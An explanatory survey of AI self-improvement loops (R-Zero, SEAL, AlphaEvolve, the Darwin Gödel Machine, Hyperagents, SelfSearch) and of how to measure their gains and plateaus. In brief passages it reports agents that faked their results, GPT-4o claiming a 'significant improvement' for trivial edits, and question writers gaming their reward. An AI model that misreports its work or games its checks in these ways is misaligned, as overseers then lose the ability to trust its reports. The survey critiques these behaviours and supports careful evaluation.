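R-Zero doesn't use the Python check. It separately trains two copies of a model: a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the challenger gets more reward when the solver is uncertain and loses reward for repeating questions. The reward is highest when the solver's most common answer comes up half the time. Nobody supplies the correct answers, so the solver trains on whichever answer it gives most often.

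*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, while the share of its training answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. This fall is hard to avoid because R-Zero takes the solver's majority vote as the training answer and looks for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, where a majority vote is least reliable. Absolute Zero instead gets the answer by running the program, which gives the right output however hard the problem is.

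Many later systems bring back some outside information. R-Few uses labelled examples, and SPICE takes its questions and answers from documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the two-role loop to agents that search for information, and relies on the search environment instead of human-written questions. A single score at the end gives little information about which steps helped, so *π-Play* (2026) also trains the solver on the steps the question-writer used to construct each question. But *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play research is still on code and mathematics, where automatic checks are available.

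A strong 2026 successor to R-Zero drops the challenger's training altogether. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, use a fixed model to write and modify problems, and score them with the current solver. The method aims to draw each problem *x* with probability proportional to

q₀(x) exp(R(x) / β),

where q₀ is the fixed model's own distribution of problems, R is a problem's score, and β sets how strongly the score counts. If β is 0.25, a score 0.5 higher makes a problem about 7.4 times as likely as it would otherwise be. To approximate this, the loop repeatedly modifies a problem and decides whether to keep the new version from the scores. Deng and colleagues report reasoning performance competitive with R-Zero's in less than half the training time. So the advantage is mainly in speed, and it fits the finding from Absolute Zero that training the proposer adds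 little.

### Models that write their own training text

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method from a team at MIT that trains a model to write notes on new material for its own training. The team gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage and had it write notes, such as a list of implications. They then trained a copy of the model on the passage and notes, and had the copy answer questions without seeing the passage. They kept the notes that led to better answers and trained the model to write more notes like them.

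After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. Adding its own notes to the training text raised this to 39.7% before the model was trained to write them, and to 47.0% after two rounds of the loop. Using notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%. So roughly half the gain came from adding notes, and the rest from learning which notes work.

SEAL was slow because it had to train and test a copy of the model to score each set of notes. This took 30 to 45 seconds, far longer than checking an answer. The model also forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones, and nothing in the reward discouraged this. The grader was less automatic than it looks, because it needed a set of good questions about each passage.

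*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and Dolev, 2026) goes further and tries to replace the human text that models first learn from. One model searches for small computer programs whose output is at the edge of what a second model can predict, and the second model trains on that output. Neither model trains on natural data. The paper presents the method as an initial proof of concept, and it is far from a substitute for ordinary training text.

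### Does training on one's own output ruin a model?

Training a model on its own output can degrade it if that output replaces all other training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models lost rare content first and eventually produced nonsense. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They call this degradation model collapse.

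Rare cases disappear because each dataset is a finite sample. Suppose a fact appears in 0.1% of documents, each round uses 1,000 documents, and each model reproduces exactly the frequencies it saw. The chance that the next dataset omits the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is gone, no later model can bring it back. If the process runs long enough, the fact has a 99.9% chance of disappearing. Real models make this worse by adding errors, which the next model learns as if they were facts.

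The usual reply is that the real data can be kept. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each round's output to the earlier data. In a simple mathematical model, this kept the error below a fixed limit, whereas replacing the data each round made the error grow steadily. In the example above, including 100 real documents a round would give a lost fact about a one-in-ten chance of returning each time, while keeping all 1,000 originals would prevent the fact from being lost from the data at all.

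Filtering is the other common defence. A good grader stops errors from passing to the next round. AlphaGo Zero learned only from its own games and became far stronger, because the rules of Go determined the correct result of each game. But a grader that checks only correctness does not preserve variety. If a model solves a problem with one method 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the grader passes both, and the rarer method can still drop out by chance.

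Most of the successful loops therefore take other steps to keep their data varied. AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, and varied its choices over the first 30 moves of each self-play game. STaR used the same human-written questions in every round and always retrained the original model. Absolute Zero prompted its model for problems unlike its earlier ones, and R-Zero penalised repetition. These measures make collapse less likely, but they don't guarantee that a particular rare ability survives.

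An average score can hide such a loss, just as KataGo's win rate hid its weakness. An operator who cares about rare cases therefore needs to run a separate test with enough of them on the original model before the loop begins.

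## Loops that rewrite code, tools and experiments

A self-improvement loop can search for better code without changing the model's weights. The code may be a program for an outside problem, the scaffold the model runs in, or a script that trains another model. In each case, a language model writes the changes, and a separate process usually runs and scores the result.

Ren and colleagues describe an early example, EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that stored its rules of thumb as code it could rewrite and test. It depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. In recent loops, an automatic grader does most of that work. These loops also start from a model that already writes sensible code, so a much smaller share of the proposed changes is useless.

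### Why keep an archive?

Most of these loops share one algorithm.

1. Start an archive with one working version and its score.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, usually favouring high scorers.
3. Give a language model the parent's code, often with a record of how it performed, and ask for a change.
4. Run the new version and score it.
5. Store it if it meets some minimum standard, then return to step 2.

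The simplest way to pick a parent is to always take the best version, but this misses improvements that lower the score before raising it. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks. A new editing tool confuses it at first and lowers its score to 36%, though clearer instructions for the tool would raise it to 50%. A loop that builds only on the best version drops the tool before trying those instructions. A loop that keeps an archive can still go back to the 36% version and build on it.

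The best score may also be partly luck, as it was for the coding agent with 80 useless variants, so building only on the top scorer would be risky.

An archive has a cost, because the loop spends some of its budget on weaker versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold, manages this with a formula. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

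w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

The loop picks each agent with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example above, if neither version has children, the weights are 0.27 and 0.20, so the loop would pick the weaker version about 42% of the time. Once the stronger version has one working child, its weight halves and the loop becomes more likely to pick the weaker version.

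### AlphaEvolve

The best-known loop of this kind is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It pairs the company's Gemini language models with automated evaluators to search for better algorithms. The models' weights stay fixed during the search.

People still have to define the task. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, a first program, and an evaluator that scores the programs the models write. AlphaEvolve samples earlier programs from its database, asks the models to modify them, runs the new versions, and stores only correct programs that rank near the top. To keep the database varied, it can divide the programs into "islands" that evolve separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type, for example the best short one and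 the best long one.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in AI. The school method multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

An algorithm with *R* multiplications amounts to an equation

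T = Σᵣ uᵣ ⊗ vᵣ ⊗ wᵣ, with r running from 1 to R.

T is a fixed table of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers that defines 4×4 matrix multiplication. Each term on the right describes one multiplication. The vectors u and v give the combinations of entries to multiply, and w gives the places in the answer where the product goes. A program can expand the right-hand side and compare all 4,096 numbers with T, so the task has a nearly perfect grader. AlphaEvolve evolved the program that searched for the 48 terms, rather than writing the terms directly.

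Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, which the method handles by treating them as 4×4 grids of smaller ones. The number of multiplications then grows as *n* to the power 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's method. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this means about 12% fewer multiplications. The count leaves out additions and the time spent moving data, so it does not show that computers can multiply matrices 12% faster.

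*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the results for all 54 matrix sizes tested. AlphaEvolve matched the best known algorithm for 38 and beat it for 14. This is a strong record, and it is more informative than the single headline result because it includes the sizes for which the loop found nothing new.

When a fast check is imperfect, an operator can use it to grade every candidate and then apply a stricter check to the final result. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a later project that worked this way. The project sought upper bounds on ω, the smallest exponent for which some algorithm multiplies very large *n*×*n* matrices in roughly n^ω steps. AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for these bounds, and each version ran for about five hours on one graphics chip. The search worked better when each version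 started from the best solution its parent had found. These runs used ordinary computer arithmetic, in which rounding errors could produce a false bound, so the researchers recomputed the final result in exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the safe direction.

### Savings that fed back into Google's own AI

*AlphaEvolve* also reports gains from using the system on Google's own data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the models that the system runs on. By Google's figures, a new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle, and a 23% speedup to a matrix-multiplication routine cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

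Those last two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. A loop that speeds up one component soon reaches such a limit, and further gains then have to come from other components.

The system helped to produce its successor, but the feedback was weak because a 1% saving makes the next model slightly cheaper to train without making it better at finding further savings. People also chose which parts of Google's systems to optimise. The figures come from Google, which benefits from them, though the company has evidently kept using the method. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google had deployed its algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure. An update to a Google Cloud post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) adds that the system became generally available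 in July 2026, so outsiders can now test it on their own problems.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves the agent that writes the changes. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks.

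The first agent consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one to run commands and one to view and overwrite whole files. In each iteration, OpenAI's o1 model read the log of a task that the chosen agent had failed and proposed one general improvement. The agent then made that change to its own code. It could rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but not Claude's weights, the benchmark, the rule for choosing which agent to modify or the instructions to o1.

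Full tests were expensive, so the loop ran them in stages. A new version first tried 10 tasks, then 50 more if it could still edit code. The strongest versions tried 200 tasks in total. Any version that could still edit code entered the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. It had learned to view selected lines and replace selected text, and it tried again when its solution was empty or changed only the tests. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. On the same 200 tasks, OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, scored 51.0% with the same model. The loop therefore made a deliberately basic scaffold about as good as the best public human design, which is impressive but not superhuman engineering.

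Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the loop, on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Version of the loop | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full loop | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

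Keeping only the latest version achieved almost nothing, because a bad edit hindered every later one. Always building on the best version did much better, but still fell 10 points short of the full loop on SWE-bench. The winning agent's history suggests why. Its ancestors at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat every earlier version.

The comparison is less clean than the table suggests. Every version had 80 iterations, but the paper gives costs for only two reduced versions, about $10,000 each, and the full loop cost more than twice that. More of its agents could still edit code (51% compared with 33%), so more of them went on to the longer tests. The gap might be smaller with equal budgets. Three runs of the full loop on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper gives only one score for each reduced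 version. The Polyglot scores also come from 50 tasks, so a gap of 8 points is only four tasks. The results strongly support keeping more than the latest version, and moderately support using the archive over always building on the best version.

### How much of the gain was real?

The loop used test scores to decide which agents to build on, so luck probably inflated the best scores. The Polyglot benchmark allows a rough check. The winning agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about 14% on both, so the measured gain fell from 24 points to 16.5, which is still large.

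The SWE-bench result has no equivalent check. All 200 tasks come from three software projects, and most come from one, Django. The best available evidence is that the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, although none of the Polyglot tasks had guided its search. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

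One part of the set-up would worry an auditor. When o1 diagnosed a failed task, its instructions included the hidden tests for that task. It could in principle have passed on hints about the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no memorised solutions, and the Polyglot transfer supports them. Still, an operator can remove the risk by choosing separate tasks for diagnosis and scoring. (In another experiment, some agents faked their results.)

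The gains also depend on the model inside the scaffold. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, up from 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini barely helped other models on Polyglot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these increases as evidence that the improvements generalise, but differences this small could easily be chance. An operator who changes the model should retest the scaffold.

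### Hyperagents: editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine makes its agents better at programming, and it depends on that skill also helping them rewrite their own code. Getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not help them do this. The loop also relied on fixed instructions that people had written for diagnosing failures in programming tasks.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that proposes changes to the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent's only instruction was to modify any part of the code. In the main experiments, the grader, the tasks, the language model's weights, the number of iterations and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

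On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, median accuracy on held-out papers rose from 0% to 71%. The first agent scored 0% because it did not put its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0%, while a version that people had adapted to the task reached 59%. The difference between 59% and 71% was not statistically significant, so the result suggests that an editable procedure can replace adaptation by people, but not that it does better.

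The more important experiment tested whether skill at making improvements carries over to a new task. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and moved them to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it generate up to 50 new task agents. They then measured

imp@50 = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of the starting agent),

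choosing the best agent on separate validation tasks. The table gives medians over five runs, with scores from 0 to 1.

| What moved to the new task | imp@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| The evolved task agent | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| The evolved meta agent | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

This is close to the direct test for recursion, because the first and third rows have the same starting task agent and budget and differ only in the meta agent. The result is good evidence that the loop had become better at making improvements, and that this skill was not specific to the original tasks. Agents from the human-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, gained nothing when they were moved to new tasks.

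The starting agents again scored zero because they used the wrong format, so much of the 0.62 may come from noticing and fixing this problem, which the original meta agent usually failed to do in 50 attempts. The transferred skill saved time but did not clearly raise the final score. Its advantage shrank when the whole program kept evolving for 200 iterations, with transferred hyperagents reaching 0.64 and fresh ones 0.61, a difference that was not significant.

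The loop produced a much smaller gain when it started from a good human-designed grader, raising accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to what an operator should expect when a system already works.

The evolved meta agents had added tools for keeping records. One logged every version's scores and computed whether they were rising. Another stored written notes. For example, the notes recorded that one version reviewed papers accurately but rejected too many, and that a later correction went too far and accepted 94% of them. These notes let each version build on earlier results. They are also useful to an auditor who checks them against logs that the agent cannot edit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

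### Learning more from each failure

Testing agents is expensive, so a loop should learn as much as possible from each test. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier systems based each edit on a single attempt at a single task. The paper's loop can also compare one agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

They explain the advantage with a simple model. An agent has *L* components, of which *d* are faulty, and a task needs *k* of them to work. The chance of success is then roughly

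((L − d) / L)^k.

If 20 of 100 components are faulty and a task needs three, the agent succeeds about 51% of the time. When a task fails, any of its three components could be the cause. If two failed tasks have the same cause and share only one component, that component must be the faulty one. Liu and colleagues prove that comparing failures this way makes a successful repair more likely, but the proof assumes that the agent draws the right conclusion from the comparison. Their simulation also takes the size of the advantage as an input, so it can't show that language models diagnose faults this well.

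The benchmark results are more direct evidence. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with its weights fixed, rose from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot as the loop improved its scaffold. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the same scaffold. Liu and colleagues note that the smaller model beat GPT-5, but they took GPT-5's score from a public leaderboard, where it did not use the evolved scaffold, so the comparison is between two combinations of model and scaffold.

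### Improving without test scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removes the benchmark from the search. In each round, the agent reads records of earlier attempts to improve itself, including the reasoning, code changes and failed tool calls. It then edits a copy of its own code, and that copy carries out the next round. For example, an agent that had trouble reading long records might build a tool for searching them, which could later help it with a large programming project.

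Two lines of agents evolved side by side for ten rounds. One looked for missing abilities and the other for better ways to recover from mistakes, and each could read the other's latest record. The agents could edit their whole code repository, but a separate program controlled the model, the spending limits and the records. The researchers ran the benchmarks only after the search ended.

A loop like this cannot overfit to a benchmark during the search, but it has no acceptance test to reject a change that makes the agent worse. With DeepSeek models, the two final agents solved 73.0% and 71.9% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 65.2% for the starting agent. On a set of programming tasks in eight languages, one improved from 68.3% to 73.3%, while the other fell to 66.7%.

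The average of the two lines rose on all three benchmarks with both model families. Each benchmark had only 60 to 120 tasks, so most individual gains could be noise. The fact that all six averages rose is better evidence, though they come from only two searches and are not independent. Removing the records, or having the starting agent make every edit, lowered the average DeepSeek score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.9 points. That is only three or four tasks out of 120, so it is weak evidence about why the method works.

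For $4.03, SelfSearch produced a scaffold that solved 73 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which tied with the best of nine public scaffolds under the same settings. Two score-guided searches with the same models cost $7.90 and $8.59 and did about as well overall. But those searches scored each version on only ten tasks, and near 80% success such a score has a standard error of about 13 points, which makes it a poor guide. SelfSearch therefore shows that a loop can do about as well without such noisy scores, but not that it can match a loop that has a good grader.

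Yang and colleagues derived their starting agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's released code. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it solved 81.7% of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks before any search. The original starting agent had solved 20.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two weeks of rewriting had raised that only to 50.0%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tasks differed and the researchers had modified the code. But the gap is so large that the newer model almost certainly contributed more than the scaffold search had. Keeping the weights fixed therefore restricts a loop a great deal.

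### Loops that run experiments

Some loops rewrite the code that trains another model. In autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent edits the training code of a small language model and trains the model for five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen, and otherwise restores the previous code. It can run about 100 trials overnight. The agent may change the small model's design and training settings, but the time limit, test data and scoring code stay fixed. The weights of the agent's own model do not change.

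A fixed training budget makes the trials comparable and stops the agent from winning by training for longer. It also favours changes that help early. In a five-minute trial, a design that learns quickly and then levels off would beat one that starts slowly but is better after a day. An operator who plans to train a large model therefore needs to retest the winning changes with larger budgets.

The best of about 100 trials can also score well partly by luck, but rerunning it with new random starting weights would reveal much of the false gain.

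Agents can also choose their own experiments, as Anthropic's did when they studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents it calls automated alignment researchers, which study how to make models behave as intended, had mitigated all ten of their target failures. Anthropic does not present this as a direct comparison with its 28 human researchers, so it is not evidence that the agents are better at the work than people. Ten successes are also too few to show that the agents almost always succeed. If their true success rate were 74%, they would still solve ten independent problems in a row about 5% of the time.

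## Measuring how fast a loop improves and where it levels off

A self-improvement loop can change a system in every round without making it better. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote its own prompt for 101 rounds. About 30% of the words were new each time, although no test had revealed a problem that needed fixing. In one explanation, GPT-4o claimed a "significant improvement", but that edit mostly swapped adjectives and section labels.

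### What to record each round

An operator needs five things from every round:

1. The score on the development tasks that guide the loop, next to the score on held-out tasks and its standard error.
2. The cost in money and hours, including candidates that failed.
3. The number of candidates tried so far.
4. The score on tasks outside the loop's target.
5. The same scores for an unchanged copy of the starting system.

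Using the held-out scores to decide when to stop is also a form of selection, so the final figure then has to be measured on another locked set of tasks.

Performance on other tasks can fall while the score on the target task rises. Liu and colleagues compared their loop with HGM, an earlier one that learns from one failed attempt at a time. HGM's scaffold had gained 27 points on Polyglot, but it scored 13.3% on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro, where the starting agent scored 16.7%. Their own scaffold scored 26.7%. HGM's drop is small enough to be chance, but its gain on Polyglot did not carry over. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites similar results for retraining, where accuracy on the target rose while the variety of answers and performance on unfamiliar problems fell.

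Testing the unchanged copy shows how much of the apparent progress comes from measurement. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen3 model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with no training in between and one answer to each problem. The model seemed to learn 6 problems and forget 9. Most such changes came from servers handling requests in batches, which can alter a model's answers even when its settings allow no randomness. With 128 answers to each problem, the model seemed to learn none and forget one.

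Counting newly solvable problems was also unreliable. Without any training, the model solved 7 of 25 competition problems that it had previously failed 128 times each, with one lucky answer per problem. Real forgetting was much easier to distinguish from chance. Self-trained models stopped solving between 88 and 106 of 1,163 borderline problems, compared with about 8 for an untrained model.

One run of a loop is rarely enough to measure how much it improves. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) retested agents that learn from a stream of tasks by keeping written notes. When the tasks were shuffled, an expected gain of 1.5% became a loss of 4.5%.

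### How much of the best score is luck?

Picking the best of the coding agent's 80 useless variants on 60 tasks added about 16 points to the score by luck alone. In a fresh run on 500 tasks, the winning variant would probably score between 46% and 54%, which shows no gain over the original 50%.

Adding development tasks reduces the false gain slowly, because the noise falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks. The false gain would be about 8 points with 240 tasks and about 4 with 960. Even without more tasks, it would fall from 16 points to about 11 if half the variance in the variants' scores came from a set of tasks that happened to suit them all.

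Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, using loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. When the loop used 16 tasks to choose between candidates, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those tasks than on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. After subtracting the luck in the starting score, the average excess was 13.6 points with 16 tasks, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. The square-root rule predicts 6.8 and 3.4 for the two larger sets, so it is a reasonable guide, though the excess fell faster than predicted between 64 and 256 tasks.

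The false gains were most misleading when the starting instruction was already good. In the planned runs that began with one, loops with 16 tasks showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two text-sorting problems, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and stayed the same on the other.

A small audit removes this bias on average. Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions on 64 tasks not used in selection. This took a tenth as much testing as evaluating the candidates, and it cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many real gains, and confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

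### Gain per round, per day and per dollar

Three invented loops show how the choice of measure can change the ranking.

| Loop | Total gain | Rounds | Days | Cost | Per round | Per day | Per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model | 12 points | 4 | 12 | $30,000 | **3.0** | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Tests scaffold edits one at a time | 8 points | 20 | 10 | $8,000 | 0.4 | 0.8 | **1.0** |
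| Tests many scaffold edits at once | 9 points | 15 | 3 | $15,000 | 0.6 | **3.0** | 0.6 |

Each loop ranks first on one measure. A round can contain one candidate or a hundred, so gain per round is mainly useful for comparing a loop with its own earlier rounds. Testing in parallel saves days but often wastes money, because the loop generates new candidates without the results of tests that are still running.

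Yang and colleagues provide a real example with GPT-5.6 models. A search that always edited the latest version gained an average of 3.8 points over two benchmarks, for $12.35. SelfSearch's two agents gained an average of 3.2 points for $6.52. Both searches ran for ten rounds, so the first gained more per round, but SelfSearch gained more per dollar (0.48 points compared with 0.31). The difference in gains was less than one task on each benchmark, which is far too small to show which method is better.

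The cost of running the resulting agent also matters. On SWE-bench Multilingual, one of SelfSearch's DeepSeek agents cost 3.3 cents per task, compared with 5.2 cents for the starting agent. These savings would cover the $4.03 cost of the search after about 210 tasks, even if accuracy had not improved.

A loop should also outperform the same amount of computing used without one. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave each method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives averages over three models.

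| Method | No tests available | Tests available |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Original scaffold, best of five attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Evolved scaffold, one attempt | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Without tests, having the model pick the best of its own five attempts still beat evolving the scaffold. The comparison somewhat favors the five attempts, because they require extra computation on every new task, while an operator runs the search only once. But even when tests guided the search, it produced only about 2 points of reusable improvement.

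The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, where scores had much more room to improve and the games gave detailed feedback. Revising the scaffold for each game produced scores 80% higher than repeatedly refining attempts with a fixed scaffold and the same budget.

### Fitting a curve to the gains

The simplest model of levelling off assumes that each gain is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before. If the first gain is *g*, the total after *n* rounds is

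g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r),

and the ceiling is g / (1 − r). With a first gain of 10 points and a ratio of 0.7, the next gains are 7, 4.9 and 3.4 points, and the total levels off at about 33. Five rounds produce 28 of those points and ten produce 32.

| Ratio of each gain to the last | Total after 3 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 points | 20 points |
| 0.6 | 19.6 points | 25 points |
| 0.7 | 21.9 points | 33 points |
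| 0.8 | 24.4 points | 50 points |
| 0.9 | 27.1 points | 100 points |

After three rounds, the first and last rows are less than 10 points apart, but their ceilings differ by 80. (An agent that starts at 50% has only 50 points left to gain, so on that test a ratio of 0.9 could not last.)

Early rounds therefore give a very poor estimate of the ceiling. Suppose three scores, each measured on 500 tasks, show gains of 10 and then 7 points. If the scores' errors are independent, the estimated ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.46, which is compatible with almost any ceiling. Reusing the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. But even if each score had a standard error of only 1 point, ratios from about 0.5 to 0.9 would be within one standard error.

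The shape of the curve is also uncertain. In a series of gains of 10, 6 and 3.6 points, each gain is 0.6 times the previous one, and if that continues, the total levels off at 25. Gains of 10, 5 and 3.3 look similar, but if they continue as 10 divided by the round number, the total passes 29 after ten rounds and never levels off.

Real gains can stop shrinking by a constant ratio within a few rounds. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) had two Claude models revise their fixes for 55 software problems over four rounds, scoring each fix by the share of tests it passed. Claude Sonnet's average score rose by 15.6, 6.8 and then 2.9 points, so each gain was about 0.43 times the one before. Claude Haiku's rose by 9.7, 3.6 and then 3.3 points. At the ratio set by Haiku's first two gains, its total gain would never have exceeded 15.4 points, but it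 reached 16.6 in the next round.

Some loops make nearly all their progress in the first round, leaving almost no curve to fit. When Hu and Tang had a newer Qwen model improve a one-sentence instruction, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain. Averaging the gain over all 20 rounds would hide how early it came.

### What stops a loop, and what restarts it

| Cause | Sign in the records | What can restart progress |
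|---|---|---|
| The grader has no room left | The score is near its maximum, or the remaining tasks are broken | Repaired or harder tasks, more detailed scoring |
| The current version got a lucky score | Its development score is far above its held-out score | A new score on fresh tasks, a larger test |
| The model has reached its limit | Even many tries reach no new tasks | A stronger model or an outside teacher |
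| The loop has lost variety | Accuracy rises, but many tries solve fewer problems | Older versions, original data, more varied problems |
| Trials have become too expensive | Gain per dollar falls, though good candidates still appear | A cheap first test for weak candidates |

A lucky score can stop a loop that still has room to improve. Suppose the coding agent's current version solves half its tasks on average but scored 40 out of 60 by luck. A new variant that solves 60% on average would beat that score only about 12% of the time, so the loop would reject most such variants and its score would look flat.

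The fixed model affects how much a loop improves from the beginning. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used the same loop to train Gemma models of different sizes on logic puzzles. Accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4% for the model with 1 billion weights, but by 31% of its starting value for the model with 4 billion. The smaller model solved too few puzzles for its own checking to be useful.

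Training on a stronger model's solutions can improve a model on problems where self-training helps little. Xu and colleagues tested this on 22 competition problems that their starting model had solved at most five times in 1,408 tries. Training on the stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11 of them, while three forms of self-training improved results on 0 to 2. The evidence was inconclusive on the ten problems that the starting model had never solved.

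*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that weak self-checking or lost variety alone can stop a loop. A loop can also run out of useful training data. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what it can from its data, further training is much like training on its own output. It also cites research that attributes plateaus in self-play to question writers that learn to game their reward. More rounds would not fix either problem.

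Cost can stop a loop long before it reaches a hard limit. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many test tasks. If each round's gain is 0.7 times the previous one, the number of tasks needed roughly doubles every round and by the sixth is about 35 times the original. Good candidates also become rarer. In one of Hu and Tang's tests that started from a good instruction, only 5% of rewrites helped. At that rate, finding one useful change would take about 20 iterations, which would cost about $5,500 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's average of about $275 per iteration.

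An operator needs a rule that distinguishes a plateau from one bad round before changing the loop. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) divides each gain by the amount of training data added, smooths the results, and declares a plateau only if the smoothed values stay below a set threshold for several consecutive rounds. The loop then diagnoses its failures in more detail before trying harder problems and related tasks. This order is sensible because a better diagnosis may show that the model can still learn from the old tasks.

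### Is the set of possible improvements fixed?

In September 2026, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed a general explanation for levelling off. They argue that a loop must level off if the set of changes it can reach is fixed, and can avoid this only if the set keeps growing. Let V measure quality, B be the highest quality within reach, z₀ the starting draft, and η₁, η₂ and so on the gains in each round. The gains cannot add up to more than the room available:

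η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(z₀).
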